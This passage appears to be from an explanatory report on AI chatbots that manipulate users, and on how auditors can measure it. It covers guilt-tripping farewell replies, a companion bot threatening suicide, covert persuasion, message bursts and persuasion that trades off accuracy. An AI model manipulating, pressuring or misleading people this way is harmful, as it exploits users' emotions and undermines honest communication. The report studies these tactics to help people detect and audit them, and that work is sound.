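To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

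| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
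| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain farewell. The paper's headline claim is that they raised engagement "by up to 14x", but the multiple is so large because people who got a plain farewell sent almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply held people for an extra 82 seconds. The participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment can't show how long the same reply would hold someone who had a real reason to leave.

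Curiosity best explained the effect of the missing-out reply. In every conversation the researchers read that continued after this reply, the participant showed curiosity, often by asking what the chatbot wanted to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies but none of the extra time, perhaps because people told the chatbot off and then left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. Many participants stayed out of politeness, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening when the chatbot "grabbed" them by the arm.

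These explanations are less certain than the effect itself, because participants reported their feelings only after the conversation had ended, and someone who had asked a question would naturally remember being curious. A further experiment with 1,160 people supports the role of curiosity, since the missing-out reply raised it and left enjoyment unchanged. The reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat.

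### Why missing out carries so little risk

A company that watches for complaints would probably catch the needy and coercive replies, because people who read them were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The missing-out reply did not differ clearly from a plain farewell on either measure, or on whether people thought the company should be liable or deserved to be sued.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the missing-out reply's polite, friendly tone hides the manipulation. That can only be part of the explanation, because readers rated the reply as more manipulative than the plain farewell. They seem to have noticed the tactic without minding it much. The comparison also favoured the missing-out reply, because the plain farewell in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put people off. Readers never found out whether the chatbot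 had anything worth staying for.

When a user says goodbye and a chatbot replies that it has something else to tell her, judging the reply depends partly on whether it already had something to tell. If the chatbot has stored the fact that she has an exam tomorrow, it has a reason to send a message wishing her luck before she goes. If the system generates the reply first and then invents something to follow it, the reply falsely implies that there was already something to tell her. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by reading the next message.

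If a ranking system keeps the messages that hold users longest and removes those that draw complaints, it will drop "I exist solely for you" and keep "one more thing". The company may then take the lack of complaints as proof that its messages are harmless.

### Users who are attached to the chatbot

De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to have little effect because their participants had just met the chatbot. Guilt may have more effect on people in long relationships with one. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most of the participants also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, however often she swore that she did. Another woman's companion sent notifications to her phone while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why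 she was with him and adding "I could be better."

The worst case was an AI companion that threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. A user of the platform had based the character on a mentally ill person in a novel. The woman knew that it wasn't real, but the threat scared her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. The threat fails the first question of the fair-warning test because no one was in danger of dying.

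*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes similar feelings in accounts relevant to teenagers, some of whom felt guilty about leaving a chatbot or pursuing relationships offline. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists emotional manipulation, including pressure to keep an account open, as one theme in users' stories of addiction. These reports make it plausible that guilt works on attached users, but they can't show how often it does. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, and people with dramatic stories may be more likely to post.

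AI companions may not be addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. However, people assigned a companion may become less attached than people who seek one out.

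### Messages that adapt to the user's state

A system could also adjust its emotional pressure to how someone is reacting. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions on subjects such as education or social media. In two of the conversations, the researchers gave the chatbot these measurements and instructed it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the session.

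While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's view on a seven-point scale. Participants moved towards that view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot read people's emotions and exploited them. Wei and colleagues did not test whether it had inferred anyone's state correctly. They also switched the measurements and the instruction to adapt on and off together, so the instruction may explain some of the effect. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might sound more persuasive regardless of a person's heart rate. A useful next test would give the chatbot the same instruction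 with another person's heart rate.

After the researchers revealed the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points. Disclosure may have made people warier, but it always came in the middle of the session, so fatigue may also explain the drop. The researchers found no clear sign that disclosure reduced the sensing's effect on people's opinions. Telling users about a sensor may therefore protect them less than letting them turn it off.

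None of these experiments used fear appeals, and trials that isolate AI-written ones are hard to find. Wei and colleagues cite two recent studies of chatbots asking for charitable donations, in which changes to emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much people gave. In Google DeepMind's trials, more fear cues were associated with less belief change, and other researchers have tested AI-written scam emails on older people. Neither the trials nor the email tests compared a frightening message with a plain one that stated the same facts. For now, the best estimate of the effects of AI-written fear appeals comes from decades of research on messages written by people, most of them about health.

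## Judging the timing and repetition of messages

Most research on fear appeals tests one message at a time, but the insurance customer received eleven. Whether this makes the insurer's conduct worse depends on what "timing" means, which could be at least four things. The app sent ten messages in an eighteen-minute burst. It repeated itself, which many apps do over weeks rather than minutes. It sent the messages at a vulnerable moment, just after a flood warning. It also claimed that only three policies were left, which created a deadline that left no time to check.

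Repetition, bursts and exploitative timing can occur separately. A charity that emails on the first of every month repeats its messages but doesn't send them in bursts. A single text can exploit a vulnerable moment if it goes to someone who was bereaved the day before.

Researchers know most about repetition and least about bursts. No trial seems to have compared a burst of AI-written messages with the same messages spread over two weeks. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments, mostly on trivia, and from advertising research.

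### Why repeated claims seem truer

People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement takes less effort to read, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement seem more coherent. Under either explanation, repetition should make both true and false claims more believable.

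*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17.

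Repetition also worked when the second version was worded differently. Only 16 of the 366 estimates were for reworded repeats, but the effect was at least as large as for exact repeats. This matters for AI-written messages because a model can easily generate ten different wordings of the same claim about a shortage. Agrawal recommends varying the wording of notifications because people learn to dismiss ones that look the same. A false claim that is reworded each time might therefore keep the benefit of repetition and still get noticed.

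The most realistic test used text messages. For *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel texted trivia to 435 Americans five times a day for 15 days. Some of it was false, such as the claim that Lima is the capital of Chile, and the participants knew that some of it would be. By the end they had seen some statements once and others up to 16 times. Belief followed a curve of this form:

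belief = a + b × ln(n)

Here n is the number of times someone has seen the statement, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, going from one view to two raises belief as much as going from eight to sixteen. Repetition raised belief in true and false statements about equally, although people still rated the true ones 0.93 points higher on a six-point scale.

Fazio and colleagues also compared statements sent on consecutive days with statements spread evenly over the period, and found no clear difference. Even the faster schedule sent each statement only once a day, so the result is weak evidence about messages sent two minutes apart. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) used shorter gaps, showing people trivia statements up to nine times in a session of about 55 minutes and, in a second experiment, up to 27 times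 in one session. A week later, belief was again higher for statements repeated more often, but each extra repetition added less. The 51 participants in the first experiment rated repeated statements 4.49 out of 6 for truth on average, and new ones 3.76.

The effect can also occur after a long gap. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found it in 567 people when the repeat came immediately, a day, a week and a month after the first reading. Fazio and colleagues note that it was largest when the repeat came within minutes.

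If the curve holds for the insurance messages, the second claim of a shortage would produce about 30% of the belief gained between the first message and the tenth, and the tenth would add less than 5%. An insurer that only wanted to be believed could have stopped after two or three messages. If the later ones sell policies, they probably do so by wearing the customer down.

The curve may not hold for sales messages, because these experiments didn't involve selling anything. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which one sentence about small loans appeared up to seven times in a newspaper interview. Repetition made the sentence seem truer, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief. Ten alerts from an insurer would surely raise the same suspicion, so it isn't clear whether a burst of alerts makes the claims in them more or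 less believable.

### When more messages stop helping

Advertising researchers have long argued about how many times to show an advertisement. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that attitudes peak at about ten exposures, while recall rises steadily and has not levelled off by the eighth. This doesn't mean that ten phone alerts are acceptable, because participants in the experiments had agreed to look at the advertisements and weren't interrupted in their daily lives.

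People usually remember repeated material better when time passes between repetitions. A burst of messages is therefore a poor way to be remembered, and a company that sends one is more likely to want an immediate reaction. Janiszewski, Noel and Sawyer (2003) pooled 97 studies of verbal learning and found that the benefit of spacing depends on the material and on how people encounter it.

Repetition may also dull the feelings a message relies on. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, texted headlines about corporate misconduct to 607 people over 15 days. Repeated headlines seemed truer, but the misconduct they described seemed less unethical. Repeated warnings might likewise become more credible and less alarming, though the study did not test warnings.

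A sender can also lose its audience by sending too many messages. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that people who get badly timed prompts from an assistant lose trust in it and often switch the prompts off. Agrawal describes a change at Instagram that penalised notifications for resembling earlier ones. Users then got fewer notifications and clicked on a larger share of them.

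The risk of losing annoyed users won't reliably restrain companies. A language app needs its users to come back next month, so it has a reason not to annoy them. An insurer that wants one sale tonight has much less reason, and a scammer has none.

### Vulnerable moments and false deadlines

The customer most needs to know about flood cover during a flood warning, which is also when she is easiest to frighten. One useful test is whether the insurer has a reason to write now that doesn't depend on her state of mind. It has one if the policy starts immediately. If the policy has a 14-day waiting period, she would lose almost nothing by getting the message in the morning, and the main advantage to the insurer of sending it tonight is that she is alarmed.

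Studies rarely vary the timing of a message while keeping its wording the same, so there is little direct evidence on how much timing matters. In the companion-app experiment on farewells, for example, every reply came at the same point and only the wording differed. Xuan and colleagues summarise earlier research on phone notifications, which found that people's responses depend on what they are doing, on the message's content and source, and on how they have engaged with earlier messages. It is therefore plausible that good timing increases a message's effect, but people who are receptive to a message may still be able to judge it.

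A deadline works by making people risk losing an offer if they take time to check it. If only three policies really remain, a customer who spends an hour comparing prices might miss out, and she would want to know that. If the limit is invented, she gives up the comparison when she didn't need to.

The evidence doesn't show that repetition makes claims more believable to people in a hurry than to people with time to think. In the studies pooled by Ye and colleagues, the illusory truth effect was 0.42 when people had five seconds or less to judge a statement and 0.37 when they had unlimited time, which is not a reliable difference. However, these experiments can't show what happens when a deadline stops people from looking something up, because researchers usually don't want participants to look things up, and Fazio and colleagues explicitly asked theirs not to.

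The same meta-analysis suggests that a deadline in the first message is a concern, because it may rush customers past judging whether the claim is true. When participants made that judgment the first time they saw a statement, later repetition had little effect (0.10). General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. A customer who stops to ask whether there can really be only three policies may therefore be better protected against the next nine messages than one who has only read a disclaimer. The protection seems to fade after about two days, which is long enough to cover a burst of messages.

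An auditor can check whether a deadline was real by looking at what happened after it passed. If the app was still selling the same policy at the same price the next morning, it probably wasn't.

### Measuring a burst from a log

Anyone with a log of sent messages can measure how unevenly they were spaced. The standard measure is the burstiness index, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, applied to volunteering records in the Chinese city of Shenzhen:

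B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the mean gap between events and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. A value of −1 means the gaps are all identical, a value near 0 means events arrive about as unevenly as they would at random, and a value near 1 means tight clusters of events alternate with very long gaps.

To calculate B for one customer, an auditor lists the messages the app sent her, excluding replies, and measures the gap between each message and the next. The insurance log has nine gaps of 2 minutes and one of 600 minutes.

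1. The mean is μ = (9 × 2 + 600) / 10 = 61.8 minutes.
2. Each short gap is 59.8 minutes below the mean and the long one is 538.2 above it, so σ = √((9 × 59.8² + 538.2²) / 10) ≈ 179.4 minutes.
3. The index is B = (179.4 − 61.8) / (179.4 + 61.8) ≈ 0.49.

On a scale that goes up to 1, this looks moderate. But with only ten gaps, B cannot exceed 0.5. The most uneven log possible has one gap that takes up all the time, and σ is then √(n − 1) times the mean, where n is the number of gaps. For ten gaps that is 3 times the mean, so B = (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The insurance log is about as bursty as a log of its length can be. (Some spreadsheet functions divide by n − 1 when they calculate σ, which raises the result to 0.51.)

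B also ignores how fast the messages come, as some invented logs show.

| Log | B | Most messages in any hour |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven insurance messages | 0.49 | 10 |
| The first ten insurance messages only | −1 | 10 |
| Ten emails sent two days apart, then one 600 days later | 0.49 | 1 |
| A reminder at 8 a.m. every day for eleven days | −1 | 1 |

Removing the last insurance message lowers the log's B from almost the highest possible score to the lowest, although the customer received the same messages during the eighteen minutes. The emails score as high as the alerts, although one email every two days is not a burst. An auditor who used B alone would clear some of the worst logs and flag some harmless ones, so B should always be reported with the number of messages and the peak hourly rate.

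Short logs are also unreliable because one unusual gap can decide the result. Zhang and colleagues call a record bursty only if it has at least 50 events, B is at least 0.3, and the gaps fit a heavy-tailed distribution (many short gaps and a few extremely long ones) better than they fit random arrivals. Eleven messages are far too few. An auditor with logs for many customers should calculate B for each customer and look at the spread, because merging everyone's messages into one timeline would measure how busy the server was instead of the timing each customer experienced.

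A high score doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. Of the 24,234 volunteers with enough events to classify, 66.8% were bursty, because people tend to do things in clusters. A delivery service that texts when the driver sets out, gets close and arrives will also score high, and most customers want those texts.

This is why the log needs to record what triggered each message. Bursts can come from an outside event, such as the flood warning, or from a process that feeds itself. Zhang and colleagues test for the second kind with a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily makes another more likely:

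rate at time t = r + Σ α × e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The base rate is r. Each earlier event, at time tᵢ, adds α to the rate, and the addition fades at a speed set by β. This model did better than a constant random rate for about 79% of the bursty volunteers. This is limited evidence that earlier events trigger later ones, because a series of outside shocks could also explain the events better than a constant rate.

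An auditor with access to the system can avoid the problem by looking up what triggers each message. Suppose every tap on an alert causes the insurance app to send two more. Customers who react to the first message will get the most messages, and they may well be the most frightened. If each message instead follows a new reading from the river gauge, the burst may be justified. The auditor can also read the messages in order and mark which ones told the customer something new. The insurance app's messages seem to have added nothing new after the first few.

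### How systems choose when to send

Many systems learn when to send messages from users' responses. One common method is a bandit algorithm. If an app can send its reminder at 8 a.m., 1 p.m. or 9 p.m., the algorithm tries all three, then increasingly uses whichever time gets the most taps. It still tries the others occasionally in case habits change. A contextual bandit also takes the situation into account, so it might learn to message one person at breakfast and another at bedtime. Agrawal says the language app Duolingo uses a contextual bandit to improve the timing and freshness of its reminders, and credits the method with an increase in daily users.

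An algorithm that times messages by response rate can detect when people respond but not why. If people tap most often at midnight, it will send messages at midnight, whether the people awake then are night-shift workers with time to spare or people too worried to sleep. An operator can tell which only by checking who gets the midnight messages and what happens to those people afterwards.

Health researchers try to use timing for the person's benefit in just-in-time adaptive interventions. An app for someone giving up smoking might send encouragement when her phone shows that she has arrived at a bar where she used to smoke. A vape shop could use the same location data to send her a discount at that moment. Both messages would be well timed, so good timing alone doesn't show that a system is acting in her interest. It matters more whether she asked for messages at such moments and what the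 system is rewarded for.

Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that learns from people's stated preferences, such as getting delivery alerts only after 6 p.m. on weekdays. They trained it on the daily routines of 1,000 simulated people, then let it adapt to each real user through simple feedback. The 34 participants in their study preferred the adapted assistant more often and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adjusted to them. However, they responded to phone-style scenarios, which are much easier to tolerate than weeks of real interruptions.

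### Assistants that send the first message

An ordinary chatbot sends messages only when someone writes to it, which limits how often it can try to influence anyone, but that limit is disappearing. Chen and Hiniker describe an AI companion that sent a woman unprompted notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that US political campaigns are experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

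*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes in detail how an assistant can manage its own messages over time. The design uses a queue of two kinds of planned action. A "send" action stores the text of a message to be sent later. A "reconsider" action stores only a time at which the model will decide whether to write anything. A timer also wakes the model periodically, so it can start a conversation even when the queue is empty. Each time the model decides, it may send nothing, one message or several in a row.

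The model has to reconsider each planned message before sending it, in light of everything that has happened since it was planned. In Yang's example, a user mentions that she has an interview the next day, and the assistant plans to wish her luck in the morning. When she writes that the interview is off, the assistant cancels the message.

The same rule would improve the insurance app. If the customer replied to the second alert that she lives on the fifth floor, or that she has already bought cover elsewhere, the app should cancel the remaining messages. Sending all ten regardless of her answer is a good example of what Klenk calls careless influence.

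The system can also limit how long the assistant stays silent, which is more troubling. Yang worries that a model might otherwise choose silence every time it wakes. Once the limit passes, and if the rules on contact allow it, the next plan must contain at least one message, whether or not the assistant has anything useful to say. That may suit a user who has asked for a weekly check-in, but in a companion app that earns money from attention, it would guarantee a steady supply of messages whose only purpose is to restart the conversation.

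Users have to switch the silence limit on, and Yang requires that they be able to cancel planned contact. Each operator must supply an external policy that sets the rules for permission, quiet hours and message frequency. Two products built on this design could therefore behave very differently, and an auditor would need to see the policy as well as the model. The published prototype demonstrates the mechanism with an illustrative conversation rather than a trial, so it doesn't show how people would react.

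### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best field evidence on repeated AI persuasion comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks in which people got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

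- For the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The control group used the chatbot without this instruction.
- The third group also used the normal chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues also analyzed one of the questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. The covert argument shifted that vote by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

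The difference arose mainly because the covert arguments rarely reached anyone. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw the subject mentioned.

Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive a covert argument because of the instruction was still only 0.068. A passing mention is also much weaker than a whole conversation, since the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an open one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that coached experts could match an AI once it had to reply at human speed and length, which supports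 the idea that quantity matters.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards, while many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. The effect was larger, at 0.099, among people in the stealth group whose conversations had offered a chance to raise the subject within 24 hours of the final survey. These people were not randomly chosen, so the figure is only suggestive. But some fading seems likely, because in a separate test on the same platform, the effect of a more direct conversation about social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 in three weeks.

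The study offers limited evidence that repetition does not make messages more persuasive. The effect did not grow from week to week. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. But this difference of about one conversation in eight weeks is far too small to show the effect of ten or a hundred.

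The study provides almost no evidence about bursts of messages. Its chatbot could raise basic income at most once in a relevant session, had to avoid arousing suspicion, and depended on users to start the conversation. The insurance app, by contrast, writes first, repeats itself within minutes and does not hide its purpose. Its customer is also frightened and has to make a decision that night, whereas few people in the study had a pressing reason to make up their minds about basic income.

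Although the covert arguments were brief and rare, people in the stealth group were more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, by 0.113 standard deviations on each measure. This finding probably carries over to bursts of alerts, because ten alerts in eighteen minutes are easier to notice than a few short remarks spread over eight weeks. A company that sends such bursts should expect to lose some users.

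## Checking exaggerated and misleading claims

Repetition makes both true and false claims more believable, so anyone auditing the insurance messages also needs to check their content. Checking whether each claim is true isn't enough, because a message can leave a customer with a false belief even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### Checking a message step by step

An auditor can check any message in four steps:

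1. Split the message into checkable claims, meaning statements that evidence could show to be right or wrong. "Picture your children's faces when the water comes in" contains none, so it needs the questions about fear instead. Add anything the message clearly implies, because customers act on what they take it to mean.
2. Find the evidence. For a sales message, this is usually in the contract and the company's own records.
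3. Label each claim accurate, overstated, false or misleading by omission. An overstated claim has some basis in fact but exaggerates size, certainty or scope. A claim misleads by omission if it is true but leaves out a fact that would change what a reasonable reader concludes.
4. Weight each claim by the harm of believing it. Estimate what a customer would do if she believed the claim, and how much worse off she would be than if she had known the truth.

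Suppose the flood policy has a 14-day waiting period, and one of the alerts tells the customer that she can "buy cover in two minutes". The check might then look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Label | Harm of believing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your area has a flood warning" | The public agency's notice | Accurate | None |
| "You could lose everything tonight" | A flood map and a forecast for her address | Overstated, unless her house is in serious danger | She buys in a panic, though she might also leave in time |
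| "Only three policies left" | The insurer's sales records | False | She doesn't compare prices and may pay too much |
| "Covers all flood damage" | The exclusions in the policy | Overstated | After a flood, she has to pay for some of the repairs herself |
| "Buy cover in two minutes" | The policy's start date | Misleading by omission | She thinks the house is insured tonight and leaves her belongings downstairs |

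The labels depend on facts outside the message. "Buy cover in two minutes", for example, would be accurate if the policy started at once.

A partly true claim may do more harm than a false one. Suppose the invented limit leads 100 customers to buy without comparing prices, and each pays $50 too much, for a total loss of $5,000. Suppose the partly true promise of full cover leads another 100 to choose this policy over one with fewer exclusions, and two of them later have $20,000 of damage each that only the other policy would have covered. Those two lose $40,000 in total, eight times as much. An insurer could replace these hypothetical numbers with real ones, since it knows how often it refuses to pay because of an exclusion.

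The weight helps an auditor decide what to fix first, but a false claim is labeled false even if it harms nobody.

### Checking thousands of messages

Few companies could check every message by hand. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made the largest published attempt to automate this checking in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 AI-written messages about politics. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), briefly explained its score and linked to its sources. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

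Two professional fact-checkers also judged 198 of the messages. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is a good result and shows that the model ranked messages much as people did, but its scores could still differ from theirs. The correlation would have been just as high if the model had scored every message 20 points too low. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose them to range evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes them easier to rank than a typical batch.

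The method would need changes to work on sales messages. A web search can't show how many policies an insurer has left, so the checking model needs the sales records and the policy document. The model also needs to judge each message as a whole, because "Buy cover in two minutes" would score close to 100 on its own and pass a factuality filter that blocks only false statements. It would be better to instruct the model to write down what a customer would believe after reading the message, then check whether that belief is true.

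### How a true headline can do more damage than a false one

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) measured the damage done by misleading but true content in a study of COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook. As MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains, they reasoned that a story has to be both persuasive and widely seen to change behaviour on a large scale:

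impact = exposure × persuasive effect

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments used to estimate how online content affects people's intention to get vaccinated. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single debunked item lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second was a similar test of 90 widely shared articles with 10,122 Americans, and a separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant.

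The only one of these qualities that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but falsity no longer made a reliable difference once the researchers took the suggestion of harm into account.

Allen and colleagues then predicted the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that people had shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined it with the number of views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged got 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views (0.3%), or about one view for every 27 of Facebook's 233 million US users. At 1.5 points a view, the flagged links would have lowered vaccination intentions by about 0.06 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05. Stories that cast doubt on the vaccine but had not been flagged lowered intentions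 by 2.28 points, about 46 times the researchers' estimate for flagged links, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article with a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The headline was true but suggested that the vaccine had killed the doctor. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the story.

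Some of the 2.28 points came from stories that weren't misleading, because the researchers classified stories by whether they suggested harm, not by whether the suggestion was justified. An accurate report of a real side effect would count. Flagged links may have got so few views partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people, so the results don't show that fact-checking is useless.

The totals are also rough. The researchers used results from 130 headlines to make predictions for thousands of links. People in a survey probably pay more attention to a headline than people scrolling through Facebook, so the totals may be too high. But the data left out photos, videos and text posts, which may make them too low. The estimate that about 3 million more Americans might have got the vaccine without these stories is best read as a rough guide to the size of the effect.

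A company that sends notifications knows exactly how many people each one reaches, so its auditors can apply the same formula more easily. They should start with the messages that most customers receive. A slightly misleading alert that a ranking system picks and sends to 10,000 people may well do more damage than an outright lie in a single chat.

### What happens to accuracy when persuasion rises

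Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked claims from their three experiments on what makes AI persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for an average of nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Across all the settings tested, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points.

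The model followed one of eight prompts in each conversation. It moved opinion by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.60 points (27% more) when told to focus on facts and evidence. Some well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt, including appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views.

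Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most successful method had a reward model pick from at least 12 possible replies, much as notification systems pick from drafts. It made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Giving models information about the user had much less effect, adding 0.43 points.

A single 200-word message also moved opinion, by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved it about 3 to 3.6 points more.

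Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model picks each reply (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
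| Instruction to use made-up information instead of facts and evidence (Llama-3.1-405B) | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence also lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. GPT-4.5's accuracy with this prompt differed by 16 points between the two experiments, so none of these figures is a fixed property of a model.

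The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30.0%), compared with an average of 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16.0%).

All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate, though this isn't always so. GPT-4.5 came out more than two years after GPT-3.5, and its share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher.

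### AI against expert persuaders

If people respond to the amount of information they get, AI should have a large advantage over human persuaders, who type much more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. The effects below are relative to a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

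| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The list of issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
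| AI | A prompt to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

The researchers gave the human experts a good chance to match the AI. The tournament had 1,154 entrants, the debaters included four world champions, and the best persuader in each expert group won £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had been persuasive, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

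The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to reply at roughly their speed and length. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers made one group of AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly the debaters' length. Models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day to keep the average close to the target. The unrestricted AI beat the debaters by 4.1 points, while the difference between the restricted AI and the debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

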